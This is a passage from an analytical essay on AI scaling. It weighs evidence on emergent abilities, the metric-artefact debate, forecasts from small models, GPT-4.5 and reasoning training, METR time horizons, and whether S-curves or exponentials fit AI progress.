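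The other, more serious correction concerned his argument that training pushes a model to improve its worst skills first, so that every skill grows gradually and greater size almost never "flips a switch". The only exception he knew was arithmetic. He had not known about BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests by many contributors. In May 2021, its organisers had shown two tasks on which performance improved smoothly with size and two on which it jumped at around 100 billion parameters.

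The first half of his forecast was right, but the second half was wrong about the systems people now use. Mathematics and programming are among the strongest subjects of the leading models of 2026, and both require long chains of coherent reasoning. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) has a section on reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through multi-step tasks.

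It is harder to say whether he was wrong about size. According to *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024), leading models' parameter counts grew about 1,000-fold from GPT-1 to GPT-3, then about tenfold more to GPT-4. By December 2024, the leading models were about a tenth of GPT-4's size. They had improved while shrinking, so more parameters can't explain that improvement. But Branwen's hypothesis was also about compute and data, which kept growing.

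nostalgebraist had described part of what he thought was missing. In reply to janus, he wrote that his own thinking felt like a game between a "babbler", which produces something that sounds like an argument, and a "critic", which rejects most of it. GPT-3 had only the babbler. Once it had written a bad step, the step became part of the text it had to continue. A reasoning model can write out an attempt, find the mistake and start again, and its training rewards this when it leads to a correct answer. That fits his view that GPT-3 lacked something besides size. He had not expected transformers to develop a critic of their own, however, and today's reasoning models are mostly transformers.

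### Abilities that appear suddenly

Much of the evidence for sudden gains comes from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph, performance stays near chance as models grow, then rises well above it, so nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the line from the smaller models. Their examples appear at very different scales:

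| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefiting from written working when adding eight-digit numbers | LaMDA | 40 million | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2 × 10²² |
| Benefiting from step-by-step reasoning on mathematics problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1 × 10²³ |
| Beating chance on the MMLU exam | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
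| Beating chance on Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

In the Word in Context test, a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Results on this test are a reason to be cautious when explaining why a model has failed. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Brown and colleagues suspected that its design was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that could read in both directions. Chinchilla also failed. But when Google enlarged PaLM, which still read only from left to right, from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, the largest version beat chance.

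The size at which an ability first appears can also change. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which GPT-3 performed near chance but PaLM performed above chance with 62 billion parameters, about a third as many as GPT-3. They suggest that better training data may be one reason. Training a model to follow written instructions at first seemed to help only models with at least 68 billion parameters. Other researchers soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. OpenAI then used human feedback to train one with 1.3 billion, and people preferred its answers to those of much larger models. A model that seems too small to have a dangerous ability today might therefore gain it later through better training.

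### Does the jump come from the metric?

nostalgebraist had come close to one explanation of the jumps. OpenAI researchers had reported that models with 100 million parameters thought every American president was George Washington, while models with 3 billion understood the order of presidents. He gave various GPT-2 models a list of presidents with their dates and looked at how highly each model ranked the correct name. In the smaller models, the correct name was often among the ten most likely answers without being the first. A test that counts only the first answer would miss this partial knowledge.

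In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the probability of a model getting each token right may rise smoothly with size, but that this improvement can look like a sudden jump if researchers score the model with a metric that gives no partial credit.

A task with ten steps shows how this works. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the result, the whole task succeeds with probability p¹⁰:

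| Chance that each step succeeds | Average number of steps right out of ten | Chance that all ten succeed | Chance that all of a hundred succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% | about 0 |
| 80% | 8 | 11% | about 0 |
| 90% | 9 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% | 37% |

When accuracy per step rises from 80% to 95% on a ten-step task, the average number of correct steps rises only from 8 to 9.5, but the chance of finishing the task rises from 11% to 60%. Researchers who plot correct steps therefore see a steady improvement, while those who plot finished tasks see a jump. Schaeffer and his co-authors found this pattern when they tested models on adding numbers. Quanta Magazine reported that when they measured the share of digits that were correct, the improvement with size became gradual and predictable. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute,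 that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable new abilities.

In his 2021 comment, janus used the same arithmetic to argue for the opposite conclusion, that larger models would become useful quite suddenly. A model that gets 90% of steps right almost never completes a task of 100 steps, while one that gets 99% right does so more than a third of the time. Even if accuracy on each step improves smoothly, a sum with one wrong digit is useless to someone who needs the finished result.

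nostalgebraist replied that he had not thought of this argument. He asked why the quality of ordinary text improves so smoothly, since writing also takes many steps. He suggested that an odd word rarely ruins a text outright, and that even small models choose an acceptable word almost every time. Jumps should therefore appear only on tasks that a single mistake can ruin, and only while the success rate per step is passing through the critical range.

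### Replies to the metric argument

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation in 2022. For six of the BIG-Bench tasks, they measured the probability models gave to the correct answers and found that it rose with model size, even among small models whose scores were still near chance. But they doubted that metrics fully explained the jumps, because performance also jumps on multiple-choice tests, where the model only has to pick an option. The smooth measure also didn't help them predict the size at which the scores would start to rise.

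Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested the metric argument most directly, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, then gave them 12 tests. Performance on eight improved steadily from the start. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two of mathematics problems, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. Loss depends on the text and how it is split into tokens, so that figure can't be compared with GPT-3's loss.

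Du and colleagues then scored the exams with smooth metrics. The probability that the models assigned to the correct option also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, which measures the squared error of a model's probabilities, improved earlier. But a model can improve its Brier score by spreading its guesses more evenly, without knowing any more answers, so Du and colleagues did not count this as progress on the exams.

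In the same experiment, small models trained for longer did as well as larger ones with the same loss, so size itself made no difference once loss was equal, much as nostalgebraist suspected. But some abilities appeared only at a lower loss, and earlier scores showed no sign of them, which supports Branwen. The link between loss and ability may be weaker outside such a controlled experiment. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites other researchers' finding that models with nearly identical loss performed quite differently on tasks.

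*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuities of its own and notes that Schaeffer and his co-authors allowed that some genuine ones might exist. Part of the disagreement is about what "emergent" means. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) explains that the metric argument doesn't rule out all-or-nothing scores. If people call an ability emergent because nobody could predict it, a smoother metric that makes it predictable removes their reason for calling it emergent.

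The metric argument is probably right about many tasks with several steps, but exam results suggest that it doesn't cover everything. Finding a smooth curve after a large model exists explains a jump, but to forecast one, researchers would have to choose the right measure beforehand and know how it relates to success on the task.

### Forecasting task scores from small models

Researchers have had mixed results with such forecasts. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* cites a 2025 finding that only a minority of scaling laws for task performance extrapolate reliably. Forecasting is difficult partly because developers train models further after the models have learned to predict text. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), this further training often brings out abilities that a model already had, so models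 with similar training compute can score very differently.

Tasks also respond differently to scale, with performance improving steadily on some and leveling off or getting worse on others. A New York University project, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), trained a neural network to predict these different patterns rather than fitting one formula to every task. The network predicts how a model's accuracy will change based on its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. Its average error across 66 tasks was 2.0%, compared with 3.6% for a standard S-shaped curve. The method works best when there is a trend to continue, since past accuracy contains very little information if every model so far has scored zero.

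*Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to predict how larger models will score on tests where small models score near zero. The researchers make the test easier by showing the small models the beginning of a worked solution, showing them the whole solution with some words hidden, or letting a stronger model influence the choice of each token. With enough help, small models start to get answers right, and their scores rise smoothly as the help increases. More help has much the same effect as more training compute, so the researchers can fit a single formula to both and use it to predict a larger model's score without help.

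Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using a family of models that differed mainly in scale. Without hints, models trained with less than about 10²² FLOP scored close to zero. When half the words of a solution were shown as a hint, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP scored above 7%. The researchers fitted their formula to models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP and used it to predict the score of one trained with 10²³, a thousand times as much. Their best forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true score, 25.9%. Across several families of models and three tests, using hints reduced the median forecasting error from 21 percentage points to 4.3.

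This is an advance, and van Adrichem and colleagues hope it will help safety teams predict when models will gain dangerous abilities. But the help the method gives a model must come from either worked solutions or a stronger model. Experts could write solutions for a dangerous task they already understand, but not for one that nobody has thought of testing, which is the kind of surprise Branwen's argument concerns. The researchers also knew which larger models they wanted to predict, because those models already existed.

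### Forecasts of danger and assurances of safety

The ordinary scaling law in the same study was wrong in both directions. When van Adrichem and colleagues fitted it to the unaided scores of models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP, it predicted about half the largest model's true score, an error of 13 points. When they fitted it to only the three smallest models, it predicted too high a score. If the test had measured a dangerous ability, the first forecast would have been falsely reassuring and the second falsely alarming.

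Anyone who predicts that a much larger model will have a particular dangerous ability faces this problem. Branwen said he didn't know what future models would learn as their loss fell and, as far as he could tell, nobody else did either. His argument gives a reason to expect some new abilities, but it can't show that a model trained with 10²⁸ FLOP will be able to deceive its users or help somebody make a weapon, because neither ability has a curve that people can extend with much confidence.

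The same uncertainty weakens assurances of safety just as much. Suppose a company says its next model will be safe because the present one has never completed a certain 100-step task. If the present model gets 90% of steps right, it will complete the task about once in 38,000 attempts, and testers who run it 1,000 times will almost certainly see it fail every time. If the next model gets 99% of steps right, it will succeed more than a third of the time. Testers can learn more by scoring each step, or by checking how much help the present model needs to finish.

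## What happened when systems did become much larger?

Forecasts about GPT-3's successors are now old enough to check. By early 2025, the largest training runs used about 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-3, and several people had predicted what such growth would bring. Jones got the scale roughly right and the date wrong, while nostalgebraist expected useful but banal systems. Lukas Finnveden and Branwen were more specific. Finnveden made numerical forecasts of how GPT-3's test scores would rise, and Branwen made more than a dozen predictions in 2022 and later annotated them.

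### Finnveden's curves

Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 and seven smaller models the same tests. Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, extrapolated those scores to models that did not exist yet. He sorted the tests into 11 categories, such as translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic, and rescaled each score so that 0% meant guessing and 100% meant the best result he thought possible.

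He then plotted the scores against each model's loss instead of its size. All eight models had trained on the same amount of text, far more than the small ones needed by the rule of the time, so a plot against size would have made the small models look too good and understated the benefit of growth. He used Kaplan and colleagues' formulas to convert the losses back into compute.

Most categories improved at similar rates, roughly in a straight line. A score can't pass 100%, so Finnveden drew both a straight line and an S-shaped curve that flattens near the top. He expected the lines to be too optimistic above 90% and the S-curves to be, if anything, slightly pessimistic. On these curves, near-perfect scores would take at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, at a cost of around $1 billion in 2020. He thought developers would more likely than not reach such scores with 100,000 to a million times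 GPT-3's compute. Such a model could automate a good deal of customer service and routine assistant work, but probably not most of the economy.

Arithmetic and unscrambling words did not fit the pattern, since scores on both stayed flat in the small models and then rose sharply. Finnveden's explanation was that these are narrow tasks that are easy once a model has learned the method. The steady improvement in broader skills made him less inclined to expect big surprises from scaling alone, though he did not rule out sudden progress in algorithms.

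Another forecaster, writing in the forum post *Predictions for GPT-N*, expected less improvement based on the same results. The forecaster compared scores with model size, judged most of the trends by eye, and concluded that about half of the tested skills would not improve much in larger models. One of these was the skill tested by HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a short description.

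The first check came in April 2022, when Google announced PaLM, which took about eight times GPT-3's compute. In *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022), Finnveden found that its average score was right on his S-curves. PaLM scored above the curve on SuperGLUE and below it on answering factual questions, completing passages and working out what pronouns refer to. GPT-4 followed in 2023 with about 65 times GPT-3's compute, but OpenAI had published results for only four of the tests Finnveden needed. GPT-4 did better than expected on school science questions and worse on two other tests, and its average was again on trend. Its HellaSwag score matched Finnveden's curve, so progress on that test had not stalled.

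This is a good record for curves drawn through eight models, but size contributed less to the scores than the record suggests. Google and OpenAI had improved their methods since 2020, and OpenAI had also fine-tuned GPT-4. Both changes should have raised scores above curves based on 2020 methods. Finnveden thought PaLM looked below trend once he allowed for better algorithms. His average also depends on an arbitrary weighting of the categories. By 2023, models had nearly solved several of these tests, so there was little improvement left to predict. Finnveden had warned from the start that even perfect scores would be poor evidence that a model could make long-term plans or come up with new scientific ideas.

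### Branwen's predictions of 2022

Branwen wrote *Scaling hypothesis revisited* about the two years to come, and later added notes on how it had gone, some of them dated 2025. He marked his own work and had attached no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a proper score. The clearest predictions fared as follows:

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Dense models will stop growing, with PaLM the largest | Apparently right |
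| Letting models reason in writing will keep bringing gains | Right |
| Mathematics may be close to an abrupt advance | Right, though mostly after 2024 |
| Neural networks will take over the analysis of tables of data | Largely right, by Branwen's own account |
| Large companies will not give the public direct access to their models | Wrong |
| The largest vision models will become hard to fool | Unproven |
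| Models will go on learning naturally if training continues | Research supports it, but developers had not put it into practice |

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022) announced one with 540 billion parameters, and soon afterwards Branwen predicted that nobody would build a larger one. He reasoned from the new Chinchilla law, which implied that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Two years later, Meta's Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its leading models, so one of them may be an exception. The prediction also didn't cover sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and have since become common.

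Branwen was less confident about mathematics, which he listed among his "wildcards" with a "perhaps". He thought it possible because language models could now write code, reason in writing and draw on what people had written about mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's models, with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* (2026), the company later claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how quickly any program can solve certain logic puzzles. OpenAI published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, but a group including two of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis in 1999 has yet to finish verifying and explaining it.

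Branwen predicted the technology more accurately than the behavior of the companies selling it. By his own account, his most important mistake was expecting large companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let people use their strongest models directly. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its popularity panicked the others into following.

Branwen expected the largest vision models to resist adversarial examples without special training. These are images with tiny deliberate changes that make a model mistake one object for another. By 2025 he could say only that this was not yet proven, because researchers had turned to smaller models and dropped the question. He was wrong that the field would soon confirm his prediction, but nobody has shown that size doesn't help.

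### From GPT-4 to GPT-6

Once models had nearly solved the tests of 2020, researchers needed harder tests and a way to compare models tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 125.8 on it, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

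METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then gives the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In METR's table of January 2026, the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, a 61-fold rise in under two and a half years. METR later found that an assumption in its method had inflated recent figures by up to a fifth.

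By May 2026 the tasks were too easy to measure the best models accurately. METR could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it called any measurement above that unreliable.

Some of the early growth on METR's time-horizon chart exaggerates how much models had improved. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for a model as the logarithm of the time they take humans increases. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for models. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through the easier range soon after GPT-4.

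ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined the uncertainty about how long people take to do METR's tasks. If METR's human times were wrong by as much as people differ from one another, every horizon could be 2.3 times too high or too low. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The chart is therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of how long a task they can do today. METR may also have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test.

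ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system picks up new skills by having it play unfamiliar puzzle games. When the ARC Prize foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that Astra scored 62.7% in a run that cost $26,000. The run used the foundation's standard harness, software that connects the model to the games and lets it keep notes as it plays.

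Astra scored 99.9% with a harness built around OpenAI's own features. It also needed fewer than half as many actions per level as people did, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026). ARC Prize cautioned that even a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, because the games are closed and predictable, unlike the world.

In April 2026, Epoch AI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a 16,000-line toolkit for biological data without human help, a task its researchers believe would take an engineer weeks (*Our latest work*, 2026). However, a rebuilt program is unusually easy to check, because anyone can compare its output with the original's. Games with a score and proofs in Lean are also easy to check.

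### Weaker results on open-ended work

In November 2026 METR published results on new tasks, some much longer than the old ones and some more open-ended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported both rapid progress and growing difficulty in measuring it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that takes judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

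Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's time horizons badly overstate what AI can do at work, based on data that OpenAI and Google have released about how their own staff use it. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Naam attributes this to researchers building benchmarks from tasks that a machine can mark, which are tidier than most real work.

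Naam's evidence covers two companies, and the comparison of growth rates covers only a few months. Staff also choose which tasks to give the models, and if they give better models messier tasks, success rates will rise more slowly than ability. But Naam's finding is consistent with METR's own results on open-ended tasks, and he accepts that the models' abilities are impressive.

During an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, METR found a gap between employees' estimates of their own productivity and the progress of the company's models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Yet since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved only 1.9 times as fast as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8),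 measured on the company's version of Epoch's index.

The figures differ partly because 12 refers to the newest model and 1.9 to a whole year. Staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them, or AI may speed up some parts of the work twelvefold while others, such as waiting for experiments to finish, take as long as before. In any case, people's reports of their own output are a poor guide to how much faster the finished product improves.

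### GPT-4.5 as a test of size

None of these measurements shows what caused the gains. Developers enlarged their models, improved algorithms and data, added reinforcement learning, used more inference compute and built better software around the models, often all at once. The closest public test of size alone is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Its pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4's. It did not write out its reasoning before answering, and OpenAI called it "our last non-chain-of-thought model", according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025).

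OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) compares it with GPT-4o, the company's standard model at the time, and with o3-mini, a cheaper model that OpenAI had trained to reason in writing:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
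| Fixing faults in software (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| Freelance programming jobs (SWE-Lancer Diamond) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test listed. It answered many more factual questions correctly, and its mathematics score was almost four times as high. But o3-mini, which answered far fewer factual questions correctly, scored more than twice as high as GPT-4.5 in mathematics and much higher at fixing software. It did the worst of the three on the freelance jobs. In early 2025, training a model to reason evidently improved results on some problems with checkable answers more than a tenfold increase in pretraining did, but it did not make up for a lack of broad knowledge.

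GPT-4.5 was also expensive, at 15 times GPT-4o's price for input and 10 times for output, according to Glenn Lockwood's note *GPT 4.5*, which calls the model "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws". The Decoder reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a significantly smaller model, outperformed it in many areas. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a Claude model older than 3.7 Sonnet, and saw this as "a big disaster".

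The scaling laws predict a model's prediction error (its loss), though, not its sales, so a disappointing product doesn't refute them. The increase for GPT-4.5 was also smaller than usual. *Notes and updates on GPT-5* puts the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at roughly a hundredfold, so the step to GPT-4.5 was half as large on a logarithmic scale.

*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* offers a fairer test by comparing eight text-only Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months of 2024. Methods can't have changed much in that time, so the differences between the models' scores mostly reflect compute. Extending that relation to ten times GPT-4's compute gives an expected score for GPT-4.5, which the actual model matched or beat.

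GPT-4.5 still differed from earlier models in more than size. OpenAI had changed the architecture, used data from smaller models and, according to its *GPT-4.5 system card* (2025), added new supervision techniques. All of these should have helped, so size may have contributed less than the table suggests. On the other hand, comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o makes the step from GPT-4 look smaller than it was, because GPT-4o already included a year's improvements on GPT-4.

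### Gains that did not come from size

GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Yet it was probably the first GPT trained with less compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in how developers trained models after pretraining. Until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. Epoch estimates that this gave the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute.

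In Epoch's illustration, a company that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could get an equally good model by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on later training. Epoch stresses that the tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies from one test to another.

Reinforcement learning produced large gains for little added compute partly because developers had used so little of it. Tripling the compute for later training raises the total by only 2% when it starts at 1% of pretraining compute, but doubles the total when the two are equal. Epoch cites an estimate that compute for later training could grow tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% to equality in eight months. Epoch therefore expected large gains from little added compute to last not much more than a year, and GPT-6 to need more compute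 than GPT-4.5. OpenAI hasn't published the compute figure that would show whether GPT-6 did.

Figures for the compute used in a final training run also leave out the experiments that led to it. Most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and projected $9 billion for 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. Better methods also depended on scale, but of the research effort rather than of any one model.

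GPT-5 was not the only case. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute. One of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, has a time horizon of an hour in METR's January 2026 table, about 17 times GPT-4's. By GPT-3's formula, tripling the compute lowers the loss by only 5%. Much of the rise in time horizon was in the range where Fithian found longer tasks hardly any harder, but the rise is still hard to attribute to size. Some much larger models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform their smaller competitors.

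Few public results show the combined effect of size and reasoning training. A commenter in the discussion *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimated that DeepSeek-R1-0528, a 2025 reasoning model, used 100 to 200 times less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Outsiders could compare GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model, with much smaller reasoning models, but they could not see how the same reasoning training would have affected GPT-4.5.

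More recently, AI has become a source of better methods. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up at Anthropic, and it attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. This concerns only the acceleration, and training compute growing at its old rate may still have produced a large part of the underlying progress. The evidence is incomplete. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) criticizes Anthropic for redacting METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. It also acknowledges that someone who looked only at released models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed.

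The effect of inference compute is hard to separate from that of reinforcement learning, because the training teaches a model to reason at length, which requires inference compute. The effect of the software around a model is easier to isolate, since a developer can change it without changing the model. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 Sol, and two new settings tripled its score on ARC-AGI-3. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condensed the history of a long game. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first. The model could already play the game, but the old settings had hidden this, much as Branwen said that bad prompts hid what GPT-3 could do.

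### Did the record support the scaling hypothesis?

Systems became far more capable after 2020, as people who were alarmed had expected, but developers did not achieve this by scaling up a single method. Branwen can fairly say that this supports his view. He criticized GPT-3's training objective, its data and the clumsy ways of getting answers out of it, but he saw all three as room for improvement, and developers have since improved each one. In 2022 he also suggested that a model could generate hard problems and train on its most frequent answers to them, which is fairly close to how developers now teach models to reason.

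A sceptic can reply that someone who lists a machine's defects has not predicted that anybody will fix them. Hoffmann and colleagues had to discover that models needed more text, other researchers had to make reinforcement learning work on language, and OpenAI had to notice that its model was losing track of its reasoning. Without those discoveries, the best systems of 2025 might have looked like GPT-4.5, which was knowledgeable and expensive but mediocre at mathematics. This argument is close to the weak form of the scaling hypothesis that Branwen attributed to DeepMind, in which size helps but people still have to invent the algorithms.

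The disagreement is partly about how hard those inventions were. Finnveden, who made no grand claims for scaling, wrote in 2020 that he would not be surprised if methods became 10 or 100 times more efficient within five years. Epoch estimates that reasoning training alone improved efficiency tenfold, so he was about right. The inventions also seem to have needed large models. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce successes, and GPT-2 would have had very few on a mathematics competition. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5, it said that better pretraining would give reasoning a stronger foundation. If so, size was necessary but not enough, and neither the strong nor the weak form of the hypothesis describes what happened very well.

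Progress now depends heavily on new methods, which forecasters cannot predict from GPT-3's curve. The record of such methods is about five years long, comes from a period of extraordinary spending, and gives no formula for when the next one will arrive. In 2020, someone worried about sudden new abilities could have used the size of the largest training run as a rough warning. That warning would have failed for GPT-5, which probably took less compute than the model before it, and the change that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score involved no training.

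## Could present methods stop short however large they are made?

Models have improved greatly since 2020, but this doesn't show that the same methods can reach AGI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, used the term "first-step fallacy", borrowed from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, for the assumption that a method's early success means it can eventually reach the goal. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

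In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes both brothers and gives her own version of their argument, which is that when a machine does something amazing in a narrow area, people assume the whole field has moved closer to general intelligence. Commentators hailed the chess computer Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, though making it faster would only have improved its chess. Others later described GPT-3 as a step towards general intelligence.

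Mitchell thinks earlier systems failed because they lacked common sense. The expert systems of the 1980s followed rules that human specialists had written down, and they broke down in unfamiliar situations because the rules left out knowledge that the specialists used without realizing it. Neural networks have a related weakness. They often learn shortcuts, which are statistical patterns that give the right answer on a test for the wrong reason. In mid-2021, Mitchell called it a matter of debate whether more layers and more data could produce understanding or whether something more fundamental was missing.

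Dreyfus's argument works well against a single success, but language models have now had a long series of successes, regular enough that the average scores of later models fell on Finnveden's curves. The models have also improved at translation, programming, mathematics and unfamiliar games, so the objection that a system is narrow applies less to them than it did to Deep Blue.

A series can still mislead. If the monkeys climbed a taller tree every year, a plot of the heights would be a good guide to next year's tree, but it would not show that the tallest trees stop at a little over 100 metres, or that reaching the Moon takes a rocket. Measured gains justify extrapolating a few steps beyond the last measurement, and the evidence gets weaker with each further step.

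### Two curves that start alike

Growth that runs into a limit often follows an S-curve, also called a sigmoid. It rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off at a ceiling. If the curve starts at 1, has a ceiling of K and at first doubles every period, its value after t periods is:

K / (1 + (K − 1) / 2^t)

Here are two such curves, one with a ceiling 100 times higher than the other:

| Periods | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 10,000 | Doubling without limit |
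|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 5 | 24 | 32 | 32 |
| 8 | 72 | 250 | 256 |
| 10 | 91 | 929 | 1,024 |
| 16 | 99.8 | 8,676 | 65,536 |

After three periods the curves are only about 7% apart, and a small measurement error would hide the difference. They are easy to tell apart after eight periods, but by then the lower curve has covered most of its range and the forecast has lost most of its value.

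The growth rate falls in proportion to how close the curve is to its ceiling. A curve at a tenth of its ceiling still grows at 90% of its original rate, so a forecaster has to know the growth rate very accurately to notice the ceiling.

### Fitting curves to AI progress

Nobody knows the growth rate of METR's time horizons accurately enough to detect a 10% slowdown. A reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimates that the horizons double every 4.3 months, with a 95% range of 3.7 to 5.1. Such a slowdown would lengthen the doubling time to 4.8 months, which is inside that range. The horizons could therefore have reached a tenth of their ceiling without the chart showing it. In a note for METR (2026), one of the time-horizon work's main authors complained that many people overstate its precision.

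The LessWrong reanalysis also fitted four kinds of curve, and all four matched the data about equally well. On average, a plain exponential reaches tasks that take people a month in September 2028 and tasks that take 125 years in July 2032. An accelerating curve reaches the month-long tasks in November 2027 and the 125-year tasks in December 2029. An S-curve almost never reaches even the month-long tasks. A METR researcher replied that some of these curves would probably fit badly if the data went back to GPT-2. The author then added the older models, and the quality of the fits hardly changed.

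Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, went further and argued for the S-curve. They fitted one to the 15 leading models on METR's chart, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Its midpoint fell on 6 June 2025, implying that growth was already slowing. Their curve fitted more closely than METR's exponential, but the comparison favoured the S-curve. METR had fitted the logarithms of the horizons, which gives a 10% error the same weight at two minutes as at two hours. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizons themselves, so the few longest ones mattered most. They acknowledged that the comparison was unfair and that the data alone could not rule out either curve.

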